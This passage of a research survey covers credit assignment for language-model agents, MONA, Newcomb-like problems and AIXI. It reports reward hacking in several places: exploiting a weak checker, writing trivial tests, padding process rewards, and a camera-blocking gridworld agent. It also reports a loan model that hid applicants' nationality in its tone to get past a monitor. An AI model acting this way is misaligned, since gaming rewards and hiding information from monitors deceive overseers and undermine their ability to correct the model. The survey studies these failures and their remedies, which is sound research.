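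These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the experiments differ in their models, tasks and budgets. *From Reasoning to Agentic* examined 42 of the papers in full. Forty included a baseline with matched attempts, but only 19 fully matched the model, the data and the computing budget. Ten repeated the training to measure how much the results varied, and 21 reported no uncertainty. The survey found no systematic answer to whether a developer with a fixed budget should run more attempts with crude credit or fewer with finer credit. It conjectures that finer credit becomes the better choice as tasks get longer.

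### When credit has a measurable answer

Each of these methods produces a number for every step, but the number does not necessarily measure what the step caused. The survey gives two results on when it is possible to find out what a step caused.

The first concerns experiments that return to the same state. Suppose a coding agent edits a configuration file at turn 12, and its developers want to know whether running the tests would have been better. They save the state of the whole system just before turn 12 and restore it 40 times, making the agent edit the file in 20 copies and run the tests in the other 20. The same agent then continues under the same rules in every copy. If 14 of the attempts that ran the tests succeed and 8 of the others do, the estimated effect of running the tests instead of editing the file is 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3, with a standard error of 0.15.

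This estimate is unbiased because each group's average reward is an unbiased estimate of the expected reward for its action in that state, which makes the difference between the two averages unbiased too. The proof requires both branches to start from the same state, including anything hidden from the agent, and to use the same later policy, time limit, checker and treatment of random events. Giving both branches the same random numbers can reduce the noise without changing the effect being measured.

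A step's credit also depends on the alternative it is compared with. For example, editing the file may be worse than running the tests but better than deleting the file.

Restoring the state is difficult. Rereading the text, as VinePPO does, may not exactly reproduce the model's internal state at that point, and it doesn't restore a web page or database that has changed. The survey recommends repeating branches that should be identical to measure how much they differ.

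The second result shows what can happen without restoration. An agent has to send a request to one of two servers. A fair coin decides which server a status message recommends, and the agent always follows the message. The log records the agent's choice and the reward but leaves out the message. Now consider two worlds:

| Coin | Server the agent uses | Servers that work in world A | Servers that work in world B |
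|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 1 only | 1 and 2 |
| Tails | 2 | 1 and 2 | 2 only |

In both worlds, the server the agent chooses always works, so the reward is always 1. The logs are identical, with half the entries showing server 1 and half showing server 2. But in world A, server 1 always works and server 2 works half the time, so choosing server 1 instead of server 2 has an average effect of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. In world B, these rates are swapped, so the effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. No method that uses only the log can distinguish the two worlds, however much data it has, so it can't even determine whether the credit for choosing server 1 should be positive or negative.

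An experiment would settle the question. If the developers restored a case of heads and made the agent use server 2, the agent would fail in world A and succeed in world B. The difference would also show up if the agent sometimes ignored the message and chose at random. Logged data can be enough if they include everything that influenced both the choice and the result, and if the agent sometimes takes each action in every situation. The example meets neither condition.

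A language model that reads the log and decides which turn mattered has the same limit. It can add general knowledge, such as which kinds of server tend to fail, but its answer then depends on that knowledge being right. The survey therefore treats the scores from HCAPO and similar methods as estimates that depend on a model until someone has compared them with restored experiments. Such scores can still improve training.

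### Reward hacking as misplaced credit

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want. If an imperfect final check passes a hack, GRPO gives it the same credit as a real solution. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) illustrates this with a small task. The prompt gives a rule for replacing each digit with a pair of digits, all of them 1s or 2s. The model has to apply the rule to six digits and write the 12-digit result, but the checker tests only the last pair. A model that guessed every digit would pass one time in four, and only one in 1,024 of its passing answers would be entirely correct.

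More precise credit wouldn't solve this problem. The first five pairs have no effect on the reward, so their true advantage is zero, and a perfect critic would teach the model only to get the last pair right. The credit is accurate for the checker's reward but not for the result the designers wanted.

In some reward hacks, an early action earns nothing by itself but makes a later reward easier to get. Good credit assignment can make this hacking worse because it reinforces the early action.

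### MONA: keeping later rewards away from earlier steps

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose cutting this link on purpose. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It replaces the later rewards in an action's credit with an overseer's approval:

- Ordinary training: rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + rᵢ₊₂ + …
- MONA: rᵢ + approvalᵢ

The training is myopic, but the overseer looks ahead and approves of actions that seem likely to help later. The agent can therefore learn to prepare for later steps, provided the overseer can see why the preparation is useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action. It still has an incentive to influence the approval of that action, for example by making a bad idea sound good.

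In the first of three experiments on MONA, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. A second model scored each test for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem it covered. Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both score 0.9, but the code then passes only half of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the pass rate to the score, so the thorough tests get a credit of 1.4 and the trivial ones 1.9. MONA gives both 0.9, so it doesn't reinforce the trivial tests for making the next step easier. In the experiment, ordinary training led to simple tests, high measured rewards and bad code. MONA earned lower measured rewards, but its code did better on separate high-quality tests that neither agent had seen.

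In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewriting. The correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their finances only 70 per cent of the time, so an agent could score higher by hinting at the nationality in the rewritten text. The model trained in the ordinary way did this through its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. It scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, and its performance fell sharply when the experimenters changed only the nationality. The MONA agent's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as an agent can without that information.

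Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality. The model still hid the information in its tone. They think it already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. If so, penalties from a monitor aren't the only reason a model might learn to hide information.

The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera saw a box go in. An agent that blocked the camera with one box could push both in and collect two rewards. Agents learned to do this under ordinary training but not under MONA. When Farquhar and colleagues let the agent consider more future steps, it became more likely to block the camera. When they made the approval less accurate, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the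 task well.

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In one version of the loan task, the experimenters based the approval of each rewritten application on the decisions of a second model that had stopped learning. The agent again learned to convey nationality through its tone, because this improved the second model's decisions. The same restriction rules out VinePPO's continuations and Math-Shepherd's labels as sources of approval. Both measure what a step leads to, which makes them useful but also lets them reward the first step of a hack.

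MONA reduces capability when a good plan is one the overseer wouldn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder and which MONA would have had difficulty learning. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as code that lists the expected answers to the tests, or multi-step hacks that arise for reasons other than this training. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the systems of 2025, because they expected developers to be able to detect and correct those systems' hacks.

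The approval in the grid experiment came from a known good policy, which real overseers don't have. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with classifiers trained to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or the hack.

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
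| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the original project's data. Heath's own runs had at most about 3,000 training steps instead of a million, and most settings had only one run. Heath also points out that an agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to hack it. The last row therefore doesn't show that learned approval is safe, and longer training could lead either to the intended behaviour or to hacking.

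### Whether finer credit reduces hacking

A method can assign finer credit by estimating the same reward better, as VinePPO does, or by adding a reward for each step, which gives the model something new to exploit. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a trade-off between final rewards, which are sparse but hard to hack when the checker is reliable, and process rewards, which are more detailed but come from a learned model that can be wrong.

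Several experiments have found hacking of this kind. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent with GRPO and added a process reward at each turn for good practice, such as inspecting the video and reflecting on the work. After 30 updates, the process reward was still rising but the outcome reward was falling. The agent may have spent so many turns inspecting and reflecting that it had too few left to finish the task. With the process reward at a fixed weight, the agent did worse than one trained with plain GRPO on all but one type of task.

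In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to write critiques and earned a process reward when they resembled human ones. Late in training, it repeated the same critiques many times, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the judge to check for repetition first. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) also rates step rewards as less stable than outcome rewards, and warns that models can exploit step rewards with long but empty reasoning.

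If a method adds up the scores for each step, a model can raise its reward by adding unnecessary steps. Suppose the three steps of a solution score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, because the last one contains an error, for a total of 1.9. If the model inserts two harmless restatements that score 0.9 each, the total rises to 3.7, but the answer is still wrong. The PURE method uses the lowest score instead, which stays at 0.1 however much padding the model adds. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that adding up the scores is a primary cause of reward hacking with process reward models, and that using the minimum substantially reduces it.

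Another remedy is to withdraw the process reward once it has guided early learning. In the video-editing experiment, reducing its weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented the harm. The average score on three types of task was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for plain GRPO, which uses only the final reward. This difference is too small to show that the process reward helped.

Rewards for individual steps also didn't prevent hacking in the MONA experiments. The agents with ordinary training received the same rewards for their tests and rewritten applications as the MONA agents, but still hacked, because later rewards counted towards the earlier steps.

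Process checks may help more when they are exact. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) combines the reward for a correct answer with a check of every intermediate step, to discourage models from reaching right answers through invalid reasoning. In the digit task, a check of all six replacements would catch an answer in which only the last pair was correct. No such check exists for most turns of an agent's work, such as choosing a search query or asking a user a question.

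## Reinforcement learners facing a predictor

Most of the learning rules so far assume that an environment responds only to what an agent does, but people and programs often respond to what they expect an agent to do. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) give the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and a more aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and the careful days probably turn out better. Suppose the manufacturer then makes all its cars drive carefully. Once other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks, they may cut them off more often, which makes journeys longer and removes some of the safety benefit. Comparing the careful and aggressive days couldn't reveal this effect, because other drivers didn't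 know when the car was being careful.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard example of such a situation is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, or left the box empty if it expected two-boxing.

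Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whatever the agent chooses. The average payoffs are then:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

This seems to be a strong reason to take only the opaque box. The argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already made its decision, so taking both yields $1,000 more whatever is in the opaque box.

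The two arguments correspond to two theories of rational choice. Both tell an agent to maximise expected utility, but they use different probabilities for facts the agent can't influence, such as the contents of the opaque box. If s is such a fact and u(s, a) is the utility of action a when s is true, the definitions that Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) use in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* amount to:

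- Evidential decision theory (EDT): maximise Σ P(s | a) · u(s, a)
- Causal decision theory (CDT): maximise Σ P(s) · u(s, a)

EDT counts one-boxing as evidence that the million is in the opaque box, so it recommends one-boxing. CDT treats the action as an intervention, which gives no evidence about an earlier event, so it recommends two-boxing.

EDT also has an awkward case, in which a parasite makes people more inclined to pet kittens. Of the people who pet a kitten, 30 per cent have the parasite, compared with 10 per cent of those who don't. If petting is worth 1 and having the parasite is worth −10, then under EDT the expected value of petting is 1 − 3 = −2 and that of not petting is −1. EDT therefore recommends not petting the kitten, whereas CDT recommends petting it because petting doesn't cause the infection.

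Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4 per cent of philosophers favoured two-boxing and 21.3 per cent one-boxing. Philosophers also disagree about whether the problem ever occurs in real life. José Luis Bermúdez argues that none of the proposed real cases qualifies. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) responds with scenarios in which a predictor could be fairly accurate using existing technology. With the amounts above, the predictor only has to be right more than 50.05 per cent of the time for one-boxing to have the higher average payoff.

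### What the predictor tracks

A reward learner tries both actions many times and compares the payoffs, without starting from either theory. What it learns depends on whether the predictor tracks its actual choices or only its policy.

If the predictor predicts the learner's actual choice with 99 per cent accuracy, one-boxing earns an average of about 990,000 and two-boxing about 11,000, so the learner learns to one-box. The average reward that follows an action estimates the quantity that EDT maximises. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

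In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen simulated a similar case with a robot that could repair an oil leak or leave it. For any given prediction, the robot was 1,000 better off leaving the leak, but it was 2,000 better off if the predictor expected it to repair. Repairing was therefore better on average only if the predictor was right more than 75 per cent of the time. Two standard learners, run for 10,000 rounds, switched from not repairing to repairing at about that accuracy. When a second robot instead repaired its leak with a fixed probability, whatever the learner did, the learners chose not to repair.

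Now suppose the predictor knows the learner's policy but can't foresee its random choices. The policy one-boxes with probability p. The predictor draws a separate sample from the same policy and fills the opaque box if the sample is one-boxing. The box then contains the million with probability p, whichever action the learner takes.

| p | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing | Average for the policy |
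|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.9 | 900,000 | 901,000 | 900,100 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 | 500,500 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 101,000 | 100,900 |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Two-boxing is better by 1,000 in every row, but the policy earns more as p rises. A learner that compares actions under its current policy responds only to the difference of 1,000, so it lowers p until it earns 1,000 per round instead of a million. It correctly credits each action for its own effect but doesn't credit the policy for its effect on the prediction.

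REINFORCE has the same problem, because its derivation assumes that an action's reward doesn't depend on how likely the agent was to choose it. Without that assumption, the gradient has a second term:

∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a) + Σ π(a) ∇r(a)

In this example, the derivative with respect to p is −1,000 from the first term and +1,000,000 from the second. REINFORCE estimates only the first, so it changes p in the wrong direction. Ordinary regret doesn't reveal the mistake. A learner that always two-boxes has no ordinary regret, since one-boxing would have earned nothing given the same predictions, but its policy regret is 999,000 per round.

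Bell and colleagues consider the second kind of predictor more realistic for AI systems. A program's choices can look random from outside, but anyone with its source code may be able to work out the probabilities.

### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues study such problems in a general setting they call a Newcomblike decision process. It has the states, actions and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning, but the reward and the next state can also depend directly on the agent's policy. For a policy π, let q(a | s) be the value of taking action a in state s when the environment responds to π. The policy is ratifiable if, in every state, each action π might take has the highest q of all available actions.

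In the table, always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy. Any other policy sometimes one-boxes, which yields 1,000 less than two-boxing under that same policy. The term "ratifiable" comes from ratificationism, the philosophical view that a decision is rational only if the act it selects still looks best given that decision. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the sampled action as the act.

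Their main theorem concerns value-based learners, such as Q-learning, which choose actions by their estimated values. It makes two assumptions:

- The probability of choosing an action with nearly the highest estimated value approaches 1.
- If the policy converges, the estimates converge to the true values under the final policy.

If such a learner's policy converges, the final policy must be ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. Otherwise, some other action would eventually have a higher estimated value, and the learner would change its policy. Q-learning and SARSA, a related method, meet the second condition if they use suitable learning rates, never stop exploring and face an environment that responds continuously to changes in the policy.

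Bell and colleagues also prove that every such continuous environment has a ratifiable policy, but it may not be a good one. Suppose two players with the same policy each earn 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing B is ratifiable, because switching to A alone would earn nothing, but a learner that settles on B earns half as much as it would if both players always chose A.

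Exploration normally protects a learner from settling on a bad policy, but in Newcomb's problem it can lead the learner to one. A learner that always one-boxes and has stopped exploring never finds the extra 1,000 from taking both boxes, so it keeps earning a million. Bell and colleagues' theorem for learners that don't explore forever allows this outcome, because it requires only that all the actions a policy takes have equal value, which is true of any policy that always takes the same action.

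### Learners that never settle

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner will converge. In the Death in Damascus problem, an agent must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where it expects to find the agent. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. If Death knows only the agent's policy, the agent's best policy is to toss a fair coin, which earns 5 on average. This is also the only ratifiable policy, because under any other policy, one city is safer than the other.

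An ε-greedy learner takes the action that currently looks best, but explores with a small probability ε. It never chooses with equal probabilities, so its policy can't converge here. Death can usually predict which city it will choose on a given day, even if it spends half its days in each city over the long run. With ε at 1 per cent, it earns an average of only about 0.2.

Softmax learners can mix actions evenly. They choose actions that look better more often, and a temperature that falls over time sets how strongly they favor those actions. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version of the problem where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The learners reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

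But Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner's policy almost surely never converges in another environment, the Repellor Problem. It has three actions, and the only ratifiable policy takes each with probability 1/3. Near that policy, an action's average reward increases with its own probability. For example, if the probabilities are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the rewards are about 2.05, 1.94 and 1.92. Since the most likely action has the highest average reward, the learner takes it even more often and moves away from the only policy it could have converged to.

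That environment was designed to cause trouble, but simpler games may too. In one simulation, the learner played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chose each move with the same probabilities as the learner. A win was worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In five runs, an ε-greedy learner kept shifting between moves, in cycles that grew longer over time. Softmax learners also seemed not to converge. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind of learner can converge in this game, but they have no proof.

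### Repeating what has worked

Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. He considers a learner that faces a series of similar Newcomb-like problems and repeats whatever was followed by high rewards, a rule psychologists call the law of effect. He shows that this rule leads to EDT, and so to one-boxing. He calls the proof trivial but notes that people often find the result surprising.

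The two results are compatible because their learners assign credit to different things. Bell and colleagues explain that earlier work of this kind assigns values to whatever the agent chooses, which may be a whole policy. Their own learners choose a policy but assign values to single actions. Both approaches lead to one-boxing when the predictor tracks the actual choice. When the predictor tracks the policy, a learner that scores whole policies values always one-boxing at 1,000,000 and always two-boxing at 1,000, while a learner that scores actions values two-boxing 1,000 higher than one-boxing.

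EDT implies either one-boxing or two-boxing, depending on whether the agent already knows its policy. If it does, the probability of the million is p after either action, so the action provides no further evidence and two-boxing is better under EDT, as it is under CDT. If the agent is still choosing its policy, a policy that one-boxes more often is evidence that the box contains the million, so EDT implies one-boxing.

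A learner's records can also mix the two comparisons. Suppose it plays 100 rounds with p = 0.9 and another 100 with p = 0.1, using the payoffs in the table. Most of its one-boxing happens when the box is usually full, and most of its two-boxing when the box is usually empty. Over all 200 rounds, one-boxing averages 820,000 and two-boxing 181,000, although two-boxing is better by 1,000 in each period. A learner that pools all its records would therefore favour one-boxing at first. But if it settled on one-boxing and occasionally two-boxed to explore, those two-boxing rounds would earn about 1,001,000 each, and the average for two-boxing would eventually overtake the average for one-boxing.

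One remedy is to learn how the expected reward depends on the policy. Bell and colleagues say this would in principle avoid the failures they describe, but that its practicality is unproven. An agent that already knows how the predictor works can calculate the best policy. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) does this. With boxes worth 10 and 1, it one-boxes if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55. The experimenters gave it the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

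### Evidence from actions and from plans

Everitt and colleagues face the same choice between actions and policies when they extend the two theories to agents that act repeatedly. In their model, a hidden state can influence both the agent's observations and its actions. EDT has two natural extensions, because the agent can update its beliefs about the hidden state on its next action alone or on its entire policy. Suppose an agent considers reading today and petting the kitten tomorrow. The plan to pet the kitten counts as evidence of the parasite immediately if the agent updates on its whole policy, but not yet if it updates only on reading.

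The only natural extension of causal decision theory (CDT) treats each planned action as an intervention, so neither a single action nor a complete plan changes the agent's beliefs about the hidden state.

The model must also give every action a positive probability, or an evidential agent couldn't work out what taking that action would imply.

### When an overseer gives the reward

So far, the reward has been the money in the boxes. In many systems, an overseer, either a person or another program, judges what the agent did and assigns a score. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) assumes that the agent already understands its situation and tries to maximise its score, while the overseer bases the score on an estimate of how much utility the agent achieved. Whether the agent's or the overseer's decision theory then determines the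 agent's behaviour depends on what the overseer sees.

If the overseer sees how much money the agent received, the score reflects the actual payoff, so the agent's own decision theory determines its choice. An agent that follows EDT one-boxes, and one that follows CDT two-boxes, whichever theory the overseer prefers.

An overseer who sees only which boxes the agent took must estimate the payoff. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, an overseer who uses EDT scores one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. Even an agent that follows CDT then one-boxes, because its action causes its score. An overseer who uses CDT always scores two-boxing 1,000 higher than one-boxing, so even an agent that follows EDT two-boxes.

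Once the agent has acted, CDT and EDT both imply that a one-boxer has probably received the million. If the overseer reports this estimate honestly, the agent learns that one-boxing scores better. An overseer who believes in CDT and wants the agent to two-box therefore has to give scores that misstate the likely payoff.

Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer's judgement to decide should have the overseer assign the reward before observing the results. MONA restricts approval in a similar way, but to prevent reward hacking. Oesterheld notes that withholding the results makes the reward less accurate and may slow learning. His analysis covers single decisions and leaves out the learning process, so it doesn't determine which theory a trained agent will follow. In Bell and colleagues' setting, the reward comes from the actual outcome, so the agent's own method decides.

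### Copies and similar agents

A predictor can also be another copy of the agent. Suppose two identical programs play the cooperation game from earlier. Each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. CDT recommends defecting, because one program's choice doesn't cause the other's. EDT recommends cooperating, because the copy will probably make the same choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes idealised agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so it cooperates with its copy, as EDT recommends.

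Language models have produced mixed results. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a game of this kind, the Prisoner's Dilemma, and told them how similar the other player was to them on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, collecting ten answers for each setting. Every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time when similarity wasn't mentioned. When given a score, six models always defected at 0 per cent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80, and always cooperated at 100.

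The other three behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level, often giving the CDT argument that the other player decides separately. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity, in seven out of ten answers, but never at higher similarity. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level.

A similarity score doesn't fully specify the problem. Some models treated it as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, but they still had to assume what that player would do otherwise. With the payoffs above, cooperation is better only above 71 per cent similarity if the other player otherwise makes the opposite choice, and only above 33 per cent if it otherwise defects. Most models that reasoned this way assumed defection.

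The models usually explained their choices by their own payoff and rarely by the players' joint welfare, which suggests they cooperated because they expected to benefit. But some cooperated when told only that a score existed and was unavailable, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. Part of the effect may come from the word "similarity" rather than evidence about the other player. The models also read a description of each game instead of learning from its rewards, so the experiment doesn't test Bell and colleagues' theorem. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to view EDT more favourably.

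Kundu and colleagues describe this reasoning by defining an equilibrium for games in which all players have the same options and payoffs. When everyone follows the same strategy and one player considers switching to a different one, that player assumes that each of the others will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep the current strategy. The shared strategy is an equilibrium if no switch looks profitable under this assumption.

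With b = 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Bell and colleagues show that such equilibria are also the ratifiable policies for a learner whose opponent always uses the learner's own policy, so a value-based learner can settle only on one of these. With b = 1, the equilibrium is the strategy that earns the most when everyone follows it. In the game with copies, the equilibrium for b = 0 is to always defect, which earns 0.2, and the equilibrium for b = 1 is to always cooperate, which earns 0.6.

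## Idealised agents that learn beliefs and then maximise

An agent that forms beliefs about its whole environment and maximises expected utility needs no separate rule for assigning credit, but the exact calculation is usually infeasible. Several theories describe such agents with unlimited computing power, so a lack of computation can't explain the failures that remain.

### Why a maximiser needs beliefs

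In the essay *Complete Class*, Demski explains an argument for having beliefs that starts from choices alone. Suppose the world is in one of two states and an agent doesn't know which. It has three options:

| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Play safe | 2 | 2 |
| Bet on state 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Bet on state 2 | 1 | 10 |

No option is better than another in both states. But if the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the two bets, it earns 5.5 on average in either state, so it has no reason to play safe. Maximising expected utility also rules out playing safe, because each bet is worth 5.5 if the states are equally likely, and one of the bets is worth more if they are not.

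A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does better in some state without doing worse in another. According to the complete class theorem, every admissible rule in a finite problem maximises expected utility under some prior. Conversely, a rule is admissible if it maximises expected utility under a prior that gives every state positive probability.

In the geometric proof, each rule is a point whose coordinates are its payoffs in the two states, and choosing between rules at random fills in the space between the points. An admissible rule lies on the upper edge of the resulting shape, so a straight line can pass through it with no achievable point beyond the line. The slope of the line gives the relative weights of the two states, which are the prior. For example, if playing safe had a payoff of 7 in both states, it would be admissible, and an agent that chose it would be acting as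 if the probability of state 1 were between 1/3 and 2/3.

Older arguments for probability show that an agent with inconsistent beliefs could lose money to a clever opponent. Demski prefers the complete class theorem because it concerns the decision the agent faces, whether or not such an opponent exists.

The theorem leaves out most of what a learner needs. It assumes that the agent knows the reward for every action in every state, and it doesn't favour one prior over another. An agent that gives the true state a probability of one in a billion still counts as admissible. Leike (2016) proves in the doctoral thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that if the possible states are all computable environments, every policy is admissible, even one of never doing anything. This is because, for any two policies that differ, some environment behaves normally until they first choose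 differently, then gives a reward of 1 forever after one choice and 0 forever after the other.

### AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, adds a specific prior. Its hypotheses are, roughly, all the environments that a computer program can simulate. An environment ν has a prior weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so each extra bit halves the weight. After a history h of actions and observations, Bayes' rule gives the environment a posterior weight w(ν | h). The agent's forecast of the next percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r, is the weighted average

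ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a)

The value of a history is the reward the agent can expect from then on if it always chooses well:

V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · (r + V(hae))

Here hae is the history after action a and percept e, and V is zero once the agent's lifetime ends. AIXI takes the action that achieves the maximum. The expanded formula alternates a maximum over actions with a sum over percepts, once for each remaining step.

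Suppose the agent presses a green button at time 12 and receives a reward at time 32. Under one hypothesis, pressing the green button causes the reward, and under another, pressing a red button at time 31 does. The agent didn't press the red button, so the reward rules out the second hypothesis, and the agent will press green at the next opportunity. It doesn't have to pass credit back through the twenty steps in between. One observation is enough even if the program for the first hypothesis is ten bits longer, which makes the initial odds 1,024 to 1 against it.

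The reward might also have arrived whatever the agent did. Testing this requires a trial without the green button. The formula includes the value of such a test because V(hae) depends on what the agent will believe after seeing e.

No computer can run AIXI. Leike proves that no program can even converge on AIXI's exact choices, although a program can converge on choices within any chosen margin of the best.

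### Traps and lack of exploration

A trap is a situation from which an agent can't recover, such as having chosen the wrong door when the first choice determines all later rewards. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, identify traps as the main difficulty in learning to act and ask which environments let an agent recover well enough to learn. In what they call a value-stable environment, an agent that has made k bad choices and then discovers the truth can catch up with one that acted well from the start, except for a loss that grows more slowly than k. If the loss is √k, for example, an agent that makes 10,000 mistakes loses only 100 units of reward.

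For any list of value-stable environments, they prove that some policy achieves the best long-run average reward in all of them. When the environments are deterministic, the policy treats the first one on the list as the true one and aims for the highest average reward possible in it. From time to time it tests an environment where a higher average is possible, and it discards any environment that doesn't fit the results.

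AIXI makes no such assumption about its environment, and its prior can stop it from learning. Leike's extreme example starts with any computable policy, such as never doing anything. Each environment is given a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent follows the policy, but never gives another reward after the agent first departs from it. The twins get 99 per cent of the prior and the originals get 1 per cent.

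While the agent does nothing, each twin makes the same forecasts as its original, so no evidence can change these proportions. If total reward ranges from 0 to 1, the agent expects at most 0.01 from doing anything else, even if another policy would really earn 1. It therefore does nothing for as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 that way.

This prior still gives every computable environment positive weight, and the agent's forecasts can be excellent throughout. But the regret bound for Bayes' rule covers only events that occur, and this agent never tries the actions it is wrong about.

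A Bayesian agent can stop exploring too soon under any prior, not just Leike's contrived one. Leike describes a proof of this by Laurent Orseau. One action gives a reward of 1/2 immediately, and the other starts a long route with no reward along the way. At some point the agent stops trying the long route, because the chance that it has improved no longer justifies the reward given up by trying it. If the route later begins to give a reward of 1, the agent never finds out and gets half the reward it could.

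Thompson sampling avoids this result if, after drawing an environment, the agent follows the best policy for it long enough to collect most of the discounted reward before drawing again. Leike proves that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best possible value goes to zero in every environment the agent considers. But the gap is measured from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent that has destroyed its only source of reward counts as optimal. Leike also shows that regret grows more slowly than time if mistakes are always repairable and the discounting meets some conditions. An agent that doesn't know whether its environment contains traps must either explore and risk falling into one, or avoid exploring and risk never finding a better policy.

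### When the environment contains the agent

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. Under AIXI's hypotheses, nothing in the environment can change how the agent chooses, not even damage to its computer. AIXI is also harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses don't include an environment that contains a second AIXI. In such an environment, the assumption of a grain of truth (that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses) fails.

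The most direct remedy is to have the agent predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter analyse such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. It uses one universal prior over the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so its own actions count as evidence about the environment, as in evidential decision theory.

One mathematical test of the idea uses a very simple environment, in which each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this rule, and the total probability it gives to the correct rewards falls to zero, whereas for ordinary AIXI that probability stays above a fixed positive number. The sequences that cause the failure are not computable, and joint AIXI might never choose one. Rescaling its probabilities so that they always sum to one lets it learn any deterministic environment.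 It is not known whether joint AIXI learns to act well.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) took another approach in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. They illustrate the problem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player considers only opponents that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to any mixture of these opponents is a strategy of the same kind, so two such players can predict each other. If the players also consider an opponent that copies the other player's previous move, the best reply may no longer be among the strategies they consider.

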